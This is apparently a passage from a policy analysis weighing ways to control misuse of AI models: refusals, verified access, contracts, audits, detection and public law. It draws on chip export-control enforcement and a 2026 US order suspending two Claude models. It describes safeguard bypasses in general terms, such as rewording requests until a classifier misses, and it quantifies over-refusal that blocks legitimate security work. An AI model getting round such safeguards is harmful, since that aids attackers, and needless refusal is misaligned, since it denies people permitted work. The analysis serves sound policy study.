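A law that required every provider to block the same uses would remove B's advantage. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier model developers. As a strict provider, it would benefit if its competitors bore the same costs, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

A law that treats the leading developers equally would still not cover the open-weight models a few months behind theirs, including those from countries that don't adopt the law. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that decentralising the AI industry can make enforcement harder, and that restricting offensive abilities may also degrade useful ones. A bad legal standard would do more damage than one company's bad classifier, because testers could no longer avoid it by moving to B. The case for a legal minimum standard is therefore strongest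 for uses that nearly everyone agrees are harmful and that few honest people need.

### A severity scale with a moving baseline

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale grades ways around a model's safeguards from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors first score "capability gain", which is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. If it adds nothing, they grade the technique 0 and stop. Otherwise they add this score to those for the other three criteria that Anthropic outlined after the Amazon report. They may raise the final grade above the calculated one, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it.

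Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding it then, when no other tool could, the gain would have been large. The same trick would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is another form of the question about h′ and h. With a common scale, developers and governments would have to answer it before demanding a stricter block.

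However, the baseline includes other companies' models. If two developers release equally capable models in the same week, each can point to the other's model and grade its own failure 0, even though together they have given attackers something new. The companies drafting the scale could prevent this by measuring both models against the tools that existed before either release.

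## What export-control enforcement shows about paper and technical controls

The US government has used export controls for decades to keep sensitive goods and technology from some buyers while allowing sales to most others. AI developers have only a few years' experience with the same problem. Since October 2022, the controls have covered advanced chips used to train and run AI models. Chinese buyers want these chips badly and can pay for them, so the trade is a hard test of rules that rely on paperwork.

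### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs the US export-control system. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the lists of foreign parties that BIS publishes. An exporter needs a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on the Entity List, and BIS normally refuses to grant one. The Unverified List names buyers whose legitimacy BIS couldn't confirm. If BIS still can't complete a check within 60 days, it starts moving the buyer to the Entity List. The rules still apply after goods leave the US, so a Malaysian firm that resells an American chip to a barred Chinese buyer breaks US law.

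Before a sale, the exporter often asks for an end-use statement, in which the buyer says who will use the product, where and for what. BIS also tells exporters to watch for "red flags", such as a customer who won't discuss the purpose or whose business has no use for the product. Even with this statement, the exporter must clear up any red flag before shipping, and the regulations treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

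Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a civil penalty can reach $300,000 per violation (more after adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that the exporter meant to break the law, but a prison sentence, which can be up to 20 years, requires proof of a wilful violation. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which for a large manufacturer may be worse than a fine.

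| Part of the system | Kind of control | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| End-use statement | Promise | The buyer telling the truth |
| Screening against the lists | Check before the sale | The buyer using its real name |
| Duty to heed red flags | Detection by the seller | The seller's willingness to lose a sale |
| Inspection after delivery | Detection by officials | Staff, and access to the site |
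| Seizure at the border | Physical block | Knowing which crate to open |
| Weaker chip for the Chinese market | Technical limit | Nothing about the buyer |

The last row describes the H20, which Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed to stay under the limits in force at the time. Lying could not get a buyer more computing power than the H20 had, but honest Chinese customers got the weaker chip too. In April 2025 the US government required a licence even for the H20, but it later decided to allow sales of the stronger H200. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, argue that allowing these sales helps Chinese developers train advanced models without slowing China's effort to build its own chips.

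### How many chips got through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, but the range runs from 1 to 40 per cent. People with a commercial interest tend to quote the top of the range. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, co-written by GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, gives the figure as "up to 40%" and omits the median.

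Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips was smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling from both the supply side and the demand side. On the supply side, indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Diversion means passing a controlled good to a forbidden buyer, usually through intermediaries. Epoch AI discounted these allegations, because some may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled up the remainder to account for undetected smuggling. The total depends most on that second step. If 130,000 of the alleged chips really arrived and a quarter of all smuggling is detected,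 the total is 520,000. If only a tenth is detected, it is 1.3 million, and if four-fifths is, it is about 160,000. Epoch AI considers all three rates possible.

On the demand side, it multiplied the estimated number of Chinese vendors by the volume each sells. The medians were 530,000 from the supply side and 700,000 from the demand side. Both calculations use some of the same press reports, and the demand side borrows several assumptions from CNAS, so their closeness is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Even the low end of the range means a great many chips got past the paperwork.

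The controls also made smuggled chips more expensive. Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At twice the price, a Chinese developer with a fixed budget gets half as many chips. So even a control that some smugglers evade can raise c, the cost of evasion in the deterrence condition, for everyone who buys on the black market.

### Three prosecutions

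In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in California with conspiring to export chips worth tens of millions of dollars without licences. According to the criminal complaint, their company, ALX Solutions, had told its American supplier that the customers were in Singapore and Japan. An American export officer in Singapore could not find one of those customers at its stated address or confirm that the chips had arrived. Epoch AI estimates the volume at about 1,600 H100s.

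The second case, from November 2025, involved two US citizens and two Chinese nationals. Prosecutors said that the group bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never dealt in real estate, and shipped 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia. They traced almost $4 million in payments from China, and agents stopped two later shipments. An estate agency ordering data-centre chips is an obvious warning sign. But one of the accused was the Alabama dealer who allegedly supplied the chips, and a duty to heed warning signs doesn't prevent a sale when the seller is part of the scheme.

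Both are far smaller than the case against several employees of the server maker Supermicro, who were charged in early 2026. Prosecutors allege that they sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers to a pass-through company and that brokers then moved most of the servers to China. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone. The indictment also says that the pass-through company had nowhere to store or use so many machines, which an inspection of its premises could have revealed. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the company long before the charges became public.

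American authorities also hid tracking devices in chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, but officials have to suspect the shipment first.

### Who was deterred

Listed American companies mostly obeyed the export controls. Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers stopped selling to Chinese customers once BIS had barred sales to them. These suppliers trade under their own names for decades and depend on being allowed to export. A shell company has little to lose from an export ban, and it is judgment-proof because its owners can abandon it before a fine arrives. The vendors in China face even less legal risk, because reselling controlled chips is legal there.

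The Supermicro case doesn't fit this division neatly. A large exporter may have every reason to comply while some of its employees have a reason to close a prohibited sale, since they may earn the commission and the company bears much of the penalty. An AI developer that sells model access through a large customer should expect the same problem, because the contract binds the customer more tightly than the employees who have the password.

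Supermicro and Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, account for 252,000, or 89 per cent, of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversion. The table also includes a college student with six chips. Catching ten more students like that would increase the number of arrests but barely reduce the volume diverted. If the allegations are right, most of the known diversion resulted from two failures to question large orders.

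### What caution costs honest exporters

Crosignani and colleagues, two Federal Reserve economists and two academics, collected the names of Chinese companies that BIS had added to its lists and matched them to data on who supplies whom. They compared US suppliers that had just lost a customer to a listing with firms of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but not to a listed buyer. The comparison ran from three years before each listing to three years after.

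| Outcome for affected US suppliers | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Relationships ended with other, lawful Chinese customers | 50–75% more |
| New relationships with Chinese customers | 60–68% fewer |
| Share price, relative to what market movements would predict | −2.5% |
| Average loss of market value | $857 million |
| Total loss of market value | $130 billion |

The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment also fell, and banks lent to them on tighter terms. Within three years they had not made up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries. The barred companies did better at finding replacements, forming ties with Chinese suppliers and buying more from foreign firms outside the controls. A strict AI developer faces the same kind of displacement when its users move to a lax one.

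The rows on lawful customers are the relevant ones for usage policies, because nobody had forbidden those sales. Crosignani and colleagues think that suppliers may have feared being held responsible if a permitted customer passed the goods to a barred one. That fear would be enough to stop some lawful sales. For example, an exporter might stand to earn $200,000 on a lawful sale of $2 million. If there is a 6 per cent chance that the customer resells the goods and BIS fines the exporter twice the sale's value, the expected fine is $240,000. The exporter therefore turns down all such customers, including the 94 in 100 who would have kept the rules. A smuggler with no assets has no reason to weigh the fine, so a harsher penalty for honest mistakes mostly reduces lawful trade.

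The study can't prove that motive, because suppliers may instead have expected BIS to list their other Chinese customers next, which would produce the same figures. The $130 billion also includes lost sales to barred buyers, which the government intended, so it isn't a measure of excessive caution. It is a loss to shareholders, and the study doesn't estimate the value of the gain in security. In later work, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli traced part of the loss to American mutual funds that held the suppliers' shares.

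Lawful exporters also have to wait for licences, which smugglers don't apply for. *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points to staff shortages and licensing delays at BIS that could hold up permitted chip sales.

### Checking where a chip is

An end-use statement promises that a chip will stay in, say, Malaysia. Location verification would test that promise. In the method that IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers most promising, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and it has to go there and back, so

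**distance ≤ 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2**

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. To prevent the owner from having another machine in Singapore reply instead, the chip must sign its reply with a secret key that nobody can copy from it.

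The result is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. IAPS judges that a software-only version is feasible and fairly cheap, provided somebody keeps a register of where each chip should be. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

Timing a chip's replies to check its location is a form of detection, although people describe it as a technical control. A smuggled chip that fails the check keeps working. The check also produces false positives, because a congested network can slow a reply, and a bank that keeps its servers offline for security looks the same as a smuggler who has disconnected his. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that a central system of timed checks is affordable, though not cheap, and would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also warns of serious shortcomings that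 have had too little attention. CSET would add physical inspections and have a certified third party run the servers, so that chipmakers and their customers don't verify their own compliance.

Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. When Epoch AI made its estimate in April 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent computing power abroad without breaking the rules. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced restrictions on this remote access in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Cloud providers there must now find out who is behind an account, which is the same problem AI developers have.

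#### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, opposed mandatory tracking in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the mandate, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. But Nvidia has since required some customers to use a tool that does much of what the association doubted was feasible, which makes the association's objection less credible.

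The better objection is about security. Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location feature gives attackers another way into the systems that run on the chips. Supporters reply, in Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, that the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. That addresses the fear that someone could turn off a hospital's computers remotely, but the added software could still have bugs. Without a kill switch or geofence, the check also can only detect that a chip has been moved, not disable it.

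#### The bill and Nvidia's tool

The Chip Security Act has become less technical as Congress has revised it. The text introduced in May 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) required location verification on controlled chips within 180 days. By July, a draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, 2025) would also accept periodic audits, or certification by an American company that it still controlled its chips. Such a certification is only a promise, although the firm making it has a lot to lose. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department a year and let it choose the mechanism. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who can predict the date of an audit can arrange the stock to suit. In June,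 an amendment from Huizenga (2026) put an assessment of possible mechanisms first.

In early December 2026 the bill was still not law. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, and on 3 December Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed a group of measures to restrict chip sales to China, according to Politico reporting relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

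On 30 November, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced a wider compliance programme that requires smaller cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of chips. BIS can audit the results, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips and uses data from the servers as well as signal delay.

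Such a tool could catch discrepancies like the one at Megaspeed. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites found equipment equal to about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have an innocent explanation. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but as Nvidia's chief executive he also had reasons to want the sales. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators also questioned him about an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. A seller's judgement of a large customer is weak evidence, and a continuous count of chips would reduce reliance on it.

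In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But at the December 2026 hearing he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The tool's main weakness is that Nvidia imposes it by contract. A cloud provider that wants next year's chips will install it, but a front company that takes one delivery and vanishes won't. Nvidia will then see, at most, that some chips never reported in.

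### The order that turned on nationality

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two AI models, apparently for the first time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models. An official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

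The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export law has long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This rule is workable in a laboratory, where the employer knows whom it has hired, but Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and no reliable way to establish their nationality in real time. The order didn't require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night.

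#### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government cited national security. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that it feared hostile users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. The letter gave no details. Anthropic later said the trigger was the Amazon researchers' report on finding software flaws with Fable 5, but The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* pointed to a bypass that a well-known tester had published on X on 10 June.

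Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected on three main grounds. The government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Other public models could do the same work. Finally, no developer can make a model that resists every such technique, so a policy of recalling models over narrow ones would stop the whole industry from releasing models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear, technically grounded rules.

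The government had a case for acting fast. Three days after the release of a model with the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, it had evidence of a flaw in the safeguards and no agreed way to judge how serious the flaw was. Unlike an attack, suspending access to a hosted model can be reversed. These reasons support a short pause while experts examine the evidence, but they don't justify basing the order on nationality, since an American criminal could have used the technique just as well.

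#### Why everyone lost access

Nothing in an ordinary account shows citizenship. Addresses and bank cards are unreliable evidence, since a French engineer in Texas has American ones and an American student in Paris doesn't. A driving licence doesn't prove citizenship either, and many Americans have no passport. People can also use the model without an Anthropic account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that a foreign contractor might use a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool that sends requests to it. To obey the order by blocking only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' staff.

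A rough guess at a user's nationality was not good enough either. If a user brings in $20 and each foreigner served by mistake could cost $300,000, the company should serve only people it is more than 99.99 per cent sure are American. The real penalty might have been far smaller, but no check available that Friday came close to that level of certainty. Like the cautious exporters, a company that is penalised for every customer it wrongly serves, but loses little by wrongly refusing one, will refuse everybody it can't be sure of.

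The share of legitimate work wrongly blocked (f in the net-value formula) rose to 1 for these two models, while the weaker models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests stayed available.

Access returned as the test changed from nationality to things Anthropic could check. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies by Bove's account. A company can enforce a list of named organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A classifier evaluates each request regardless of who sends it. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tried both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were already good when the order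 arrived, and an agreed test of severity might have avoided two and a half weeks of restrictions.

### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

Violations should be easier to detect with chips than with model access, yet BIS still missed a great deal. Each chip has a serial number, takes up space and draws power, so an inspector can check whether the chips listed on a delivery note are actually in the room. When someone passes on a model's answer, nothing goes missing, and a reseller's 20,000 accounts look like 20,000 customers until someone links them.

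Once a chip is in Shenzhen, it can't be recalled and will run for years, whatever BIS later learns about the buyer, so nearly all the useful checking has to happen before delivery. A developer that hosts its own model can cut off access later, as Anthropic did when it disabled two models worldwide in one evening. Such a developer can therefore accept a customer on weaker evidence than a chip exporter should, watch what the customer does, and close the account if the customer's story turns out to be false. This advantage disappears when a single answer could do serious harm, because closing the account can't take back an answer the customer already has.

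Licence terms on open-weight models are harder to enforce than export controls on chips. Chip smugglers have to find, buy and hide every unit they move, under threat of prison, yet Epoch AI's median estimate is that they moved hundreds of thousands. A model costs nothing to copy, so one leak is enough to make it widely available. When someone downloads a copy, there is no shipment for customs to inspect and usually no prosecutor to enforce the licence.

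## Choosing a control: the calculation and four worked cases

A developer that hosts its own model can refuse a request, monitor an account or rely on a customer's promise. It can choose between these controls in five steps.

1. Name the harm and who suffers it. "Hacking" is too broad, because a break-in at a hospital and a student's practice exercise need different controls.
2. Find the type of user who causes most of that harm. Casual abusers may make most of the attempts while a few criminals do most of the damage.
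3. Ask where the forbidden act becomes visible. A request for ransomware reveals its purpose. Copying a model shows up only in a pattern of many requests. A clinic that skips a promised review does so out of the developer's sight.
4. Estimate how much of the stopped harm would go ahead with another tool, and how much legitimate work the control would obstruct.
5. Compare the possible controls, alone and combined, with each other and with doing nothing.

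The second and third steps usually narrow the choice. Contracts suit identifiable users whose breach happens where the model can't detect it, while technical controls suit users who have little to lose and whose breach is detectable in their requests or pattern of use.

| Where the breach shows | Identifiable user with a lot to lose | User with little to lose |
|---|---|---|
| In the request | Refusal, with verified access for legitimate work | Refusal |
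| In a pattern of use | Contract and monitoring | Detection, with a high re-entry cost |
| Only in the outside world | Contract with an audit | Public law, or not offering the ability at all |

*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the theory behind this rule. A state can prevent an act, punish the act, or punish only the harm that follows. Prevention makes sense when offenders are hard to catch or have few assets. For example, a fence around a reservoir stops polluters whom nobody could identify, and it costs less than police patrols. But the state has to know beforehand which acts are dangerous. If only the person acting knows, later penalties interfere less with harmless behaviour. Prevention can also be too expensive, as putting a police officer in every car would be.

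A refusal, like the fence, prevents an act instead of punishing it. Refusal works for ransomware because the developer can see the danger in the request and probably can't catch the offender. But a clinic knows much better than the developer whether a doctor has read a treatment plan, so a penalty for skipping the review works better there.

### Case one: help with hacking

Suppose a hosted model receives 1,000,000 security requests a month, of which 1,000 are harmful and would each do $5,000 of damage. Refusals block 90 per cent of the harmful requests, but 60 per cent of the harm from those requests still happens through another tool. Refusals also block 3 per cent of legitimate requests. Each legitimate request blocked costs $20, for 15 minutes of a tester's time at $80 an hour. All these figures are assumptions.

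- Harm prevented: 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.4 × $5,000 = $1.8 million a month
- Burden: 999,000 × 0.03 × $20 = about $0.6 million a month

The refusals are worth about $1.2 million a month. If displacement is 90 per cent instead, they prevent only $450,000 of harm and lose about $150,000. Setting the net-value formula to zero gives the break-even displacement:

**d = 1 − (L·f·v) ÷ (M·r·h)**

Here that is 1 − 0.6 ÷ 4.5, or about 87 per cent. The developer therefore needs good reason to think displacement is well below 87 per cent, but doesn't need an exact figure. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026) argues that attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse, which would put displacement close to 100 per cent. This is a security company's opinion with no measurement behind it, and attackers still steal access to the paid models. But it is a good reason to test the blocked tasks on open-weight models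 before relying on the $1.8 million.

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) arranges much the same quantities as a ratio, which shows where an improvement would help most. In this example, there is one harmful request for every 1,000 legitimate ones, and the classifier is 30 times as likely to stop a harmful request as a legitimate one. Each harmful request it stops prevents $2,000 of damage after allowing for displacement, which is 100 times the cost of a wrongful block. Multiplying the three ratios gives 3, so the refusals prevent $3 of harm for each dollar of burden. Halving the wrongful blocks would raise the ratio to 6, while catching every remaining harmful request would raise it only to 3.3.

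#### What could reverse the result

The 3 per cent rate of wrongful blocks may be too low. At the 12.2 per cent that Campbell and colleagues found among student defenders, the burden would be $2.4 million and the refusals would do more harm than good. The rates for the three models they tested ranged from 6.6 to 19.5 per cent, and the break-even rate in this example is about 9 per cent, so the choice of model could decide whether the block is worthwhile. Those models are old, but a developer should still measure its own rate on real defensive work.

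The $20 cost is also an average, and some refusals come during emergencies, as they did for Hugging Face's defenders. Cisco Talos says switching to an open-weight model delayed the defenders' response. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team still did in hours what usually takes days, and the switch kept the attacker's data and any stolen credentials in-house. Most companies have less experience running their own models. If 1 in 100 wrongful blocks came during an emergency and cost $5,000, the total burden would rise to about $2.1 million, more than the harm prevented.

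#### Splitting the block by type of request

A positive total can hide a part that loses money. Anthropic sorts security requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories. The prohibited category includes ransomware, which helps attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes exploit writing and penetration testing. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign use includes debugging and log analysis. Suppose the million requests divide as follows, with the last two categories combined:

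| Type of request | Harmful requests | Wrongful blocks | Harm prevented | Burden | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 600 | 2,000 | $1,080,000 | $40,000 | +$1,040,000 |
| High-risk dual use | 300 | 16,000 | $540,000 | $320,000 | +$220,000 |
| Low-risk and benign | 100 | 12,000 | $180,000 | $240,000 | −$60,000 |

On these figures, the developer should stop blocking low-risk and benign requests. Blocking some of them anyway could provide a safety margin that makes the dangerous ones harder to reach. But each harmful request stopped is worth $2,000, so the margin would have to stop at least 30 more harmful requests a month in the other two categories to pay for itself.

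*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar way to sort requests, by their technical content rather than the user's stated purpose. The framework considers how directly a request contributes to an attack, how much harm could follow and how technically complex the task is. It weighs these against the request's value to defenders and how often legitimate users are likely to make it, two factors that a rule based on topic alone misses.

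#### Adding verified access

Suppose a verified-access programme, such as the one OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes, cuts wrongful blocks from 3 to 0.5 per cent. The remaining blocks cost about $100,000 a month. The developer spends another $100,000 reviewing applications and monitoring members, and the members put in $60,000 worth of time proving who they are. Criminals with rented or stolen accounts get answers to 45 of the 900 harmful requests that the refusals would otherwise stop.

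| Situation | Harm prevented | Burden and programme costs | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals alone | $1.80 million | $0.60 million | +$1.20 million |
| Refusals alone, 90% displacement | $0.45 million | $0.60 million | −$0.15 million |
| Refusals alone, 12.2% wrongly blocked | $1.80 million | $2.44 million | −$0.64 million |
| With verified access | $1.71 million | $0.26 million | +$1.45 million |
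| With verified access, 90% displacement | $0.43 million | $0.26 million | +$0.17 million |

Verified access adds about $250,000 a month in the basic case and raises the break-even displacement to about 94 per cent. It stops being worthwhile if criminals get answers to more than about 170 of the 900 requests. That limit could be much lower, because someone who pays for a verified account probably plans to do more damage than average. If each of the 45 leaked requests did $25,000 of harm, the leaks would cost $450,000 after displacement, more than the $340,000 the programme otherwise saves.

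A more accurate classifier can reduce the same burden without any applications or leaks, as Anthropic's retrained biology classifier did for patients and doctors. But it can't do much for a penetration tester, because her requests look the same as a criminal's.

### Case two: human review of medical advice

A health company that promises human review of its treatment recommendations is identifiable, and a breach would happen outside the model, so under the rule the control should be a contract with an audit.

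Refusal would be a poor substitute for nurse review. Suppose a start-up produces 50,000 recommendations a year, worth $30 each to patients and clinics, and that unreviewed mistakes would cause $400,000 of harm. Refusing them all would sacrifice $1.5 million of value to prevent that harm. Having a nurse review every recommendation would cost $100,000, at $2 each, and should prevent most of the harm.

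Curl and Rozenshtein suggest asking whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the rule, and whether the consequences are enough to deter violations. A bare promise does badly on all three questions. A start-up with only $200,000 in assets and a small chance of being exposed will still save money by skipping the reviews.

An audit changes this because it penalises the missing review whether or not an injury follows. Shavell gives the example of an act that brings someone 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty that applies only after harm deters that person only if they have at least 500 to lose, whereas a certain penalty for the act itself works if they have at least 50.

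The audit can be small. Even if the start-up skips only one review in ten, an auditor who checks 30 randomly chosen records has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. If failing the audit means losing access to the model, and the business can't survive without it, the start-up risks its whole $200,000. The auditor should choose the records and confirm with the reviewers that they did the work, because the start-up could fake the records.

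The developer can check compliance with part of the rule. OpenAI forbids customers to state or imply that an AI holds professional credentials. If an app's standing instructions tell the model to introduce itself as a doctor, a classifier can detect this and block the app. Dividing a rule this way is often worthwhile, so that the contract covers only what the software can't detect.

### Case three: bulk extraction through resellers

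A rival that copies a model through resellers is visible only as a pattern across many accounts. The remedy is to detect that pattern and to use account checks that make a new account cost the rival more than it can gain from using it.

Suppose each exchange is worth 5 cents to the rival, an account costs $10, and a ban comes after 670 exchanges. Accounts add only about 1.5 cents to the rival's cost per exchange, so the copying continues. The developer could check the identity of everyone who opens an account. If a million honest people a month each lose $3 worth of time and patience, the checks cost them $3 million a month.

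The developer can reduce the cost by requiring identification only when an account reaches 150 exchanges. If 5 per cent of the new honest users get that far, the burden falls to $150,000. A rival that stays below the limit pays 6.7 cents per exchange for accounts. One that rents verified accounts at $60 each and gets 670 exchanges from each pays 9 cents. Both costs exceed the value of an exchange, so copying is no longer profitable. It would still be profitable for rare data worth 50 cents an exchange, and the developer would then have to make the answers less useful for training.

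Anderljung and Hazell point out that detection often works better when its details are secret, just as speed cameras work less well when drivers know where they are. The 150-exchange limit works even if the rival knows about it. The methods for linking accounts are more fragile and should stay private.

Contracts still have two uses here. First, they can make approved intermediaries responsible for their own customers. An intermediary approved by OpenAI has a reputation and a business to lose, and it may be able to spot a false customer more cheaply than OpenAI can. Second, they can cover the sale of old answers. OpenAI prohibits customers from supplying answers they obtained earlier as training material for a rival model, and only the contract covers such a sale because it leaves no pattern on OpenAI's service.

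The developer gets much of the benefit of preventing copying, while honest users bear the burden of the checks. OpenAI argues that copying is also a safety problem, because a copy can acquire the original model's abilities without its safeguards. That argument is stronger for hacking or biology than for customer-service writing, so the strictest checks belong on accounts that extract dangerous skills.

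### Case four: a forbidden use of an open-weight model

Someone downloads an image model and uses it to make fake nude pictures of a classmate. The licence forbids this, but the developer doesn't know who the user is and has no account to close. A built-in refusal doesn't work well either. Anderljung and Hazell report that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image model, could switch off its safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

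The developer can do more before release. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, it removed explicit images from the training data, so to generate such images a user has to retrain the model instead of deleting a filter. This stops some casual abusers, but others can use an older model or one that someone else has retrained.

Public law has to act on the use itself. Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all US states prohibit sexual deepfakes made without consent, and that the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove them when notified. The law can therefore work through a company that has assets and can see the picture, even if nobody can find the person who made it. It also uses information the victim already has. In Shavell's analysis, relying on private reports is efficient when victims can identify a violation more easily than officials can.

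Suppose people post 1,000 such images a month, each causing $2,000 of harm, three-quarters of it after the first two days. If victims report 60 per cent of the images and platforms remove those within two days, the law prevents 45 per cent of the harm, or $900,000 a month. Suppose also that a removable filter deters 20 per cent of the people who make these images, but four-fifths of those it deters use another tool. The filter then prevents only $80,000 of harm a month. It may still be worth including, because an artist it wrongly blocks can remove it as easily as an abuser can.

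The law can't help with pictures that circulate privately and never reach the victim or a platform. It also works less well when the harm is harder to define. Federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's laws on election deepfakes because the laws' broad scope could discourage parody and satire.

### How the controls depend on each other

Each case favours one main control, but none of the controls works as well alone. The terms of service give a developer the right to ban accounts, and bans make it harder to get past a refusal by retrying. Suppose a classifier misses 5 per cent of harmful requests, with each attempt independent of the others. Without bans, an attacker can keep rewording his request on one account until he succeeds. If the developer closes each account after five blocked attempts, the attacker has a 23 per cent chance of success per account and needs about 4.4 accounts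 on average. That adds about $44 to his costs at $10 an account, or about $880 if identity checks raise the price to $200.

If the same ban were automatic, a tester who sends 200 legitimate requests a month, with 3 per cent wrongly blocked, would collect six blocks and lose her account. The blocks should therefore prompt a person to review what she was doing.

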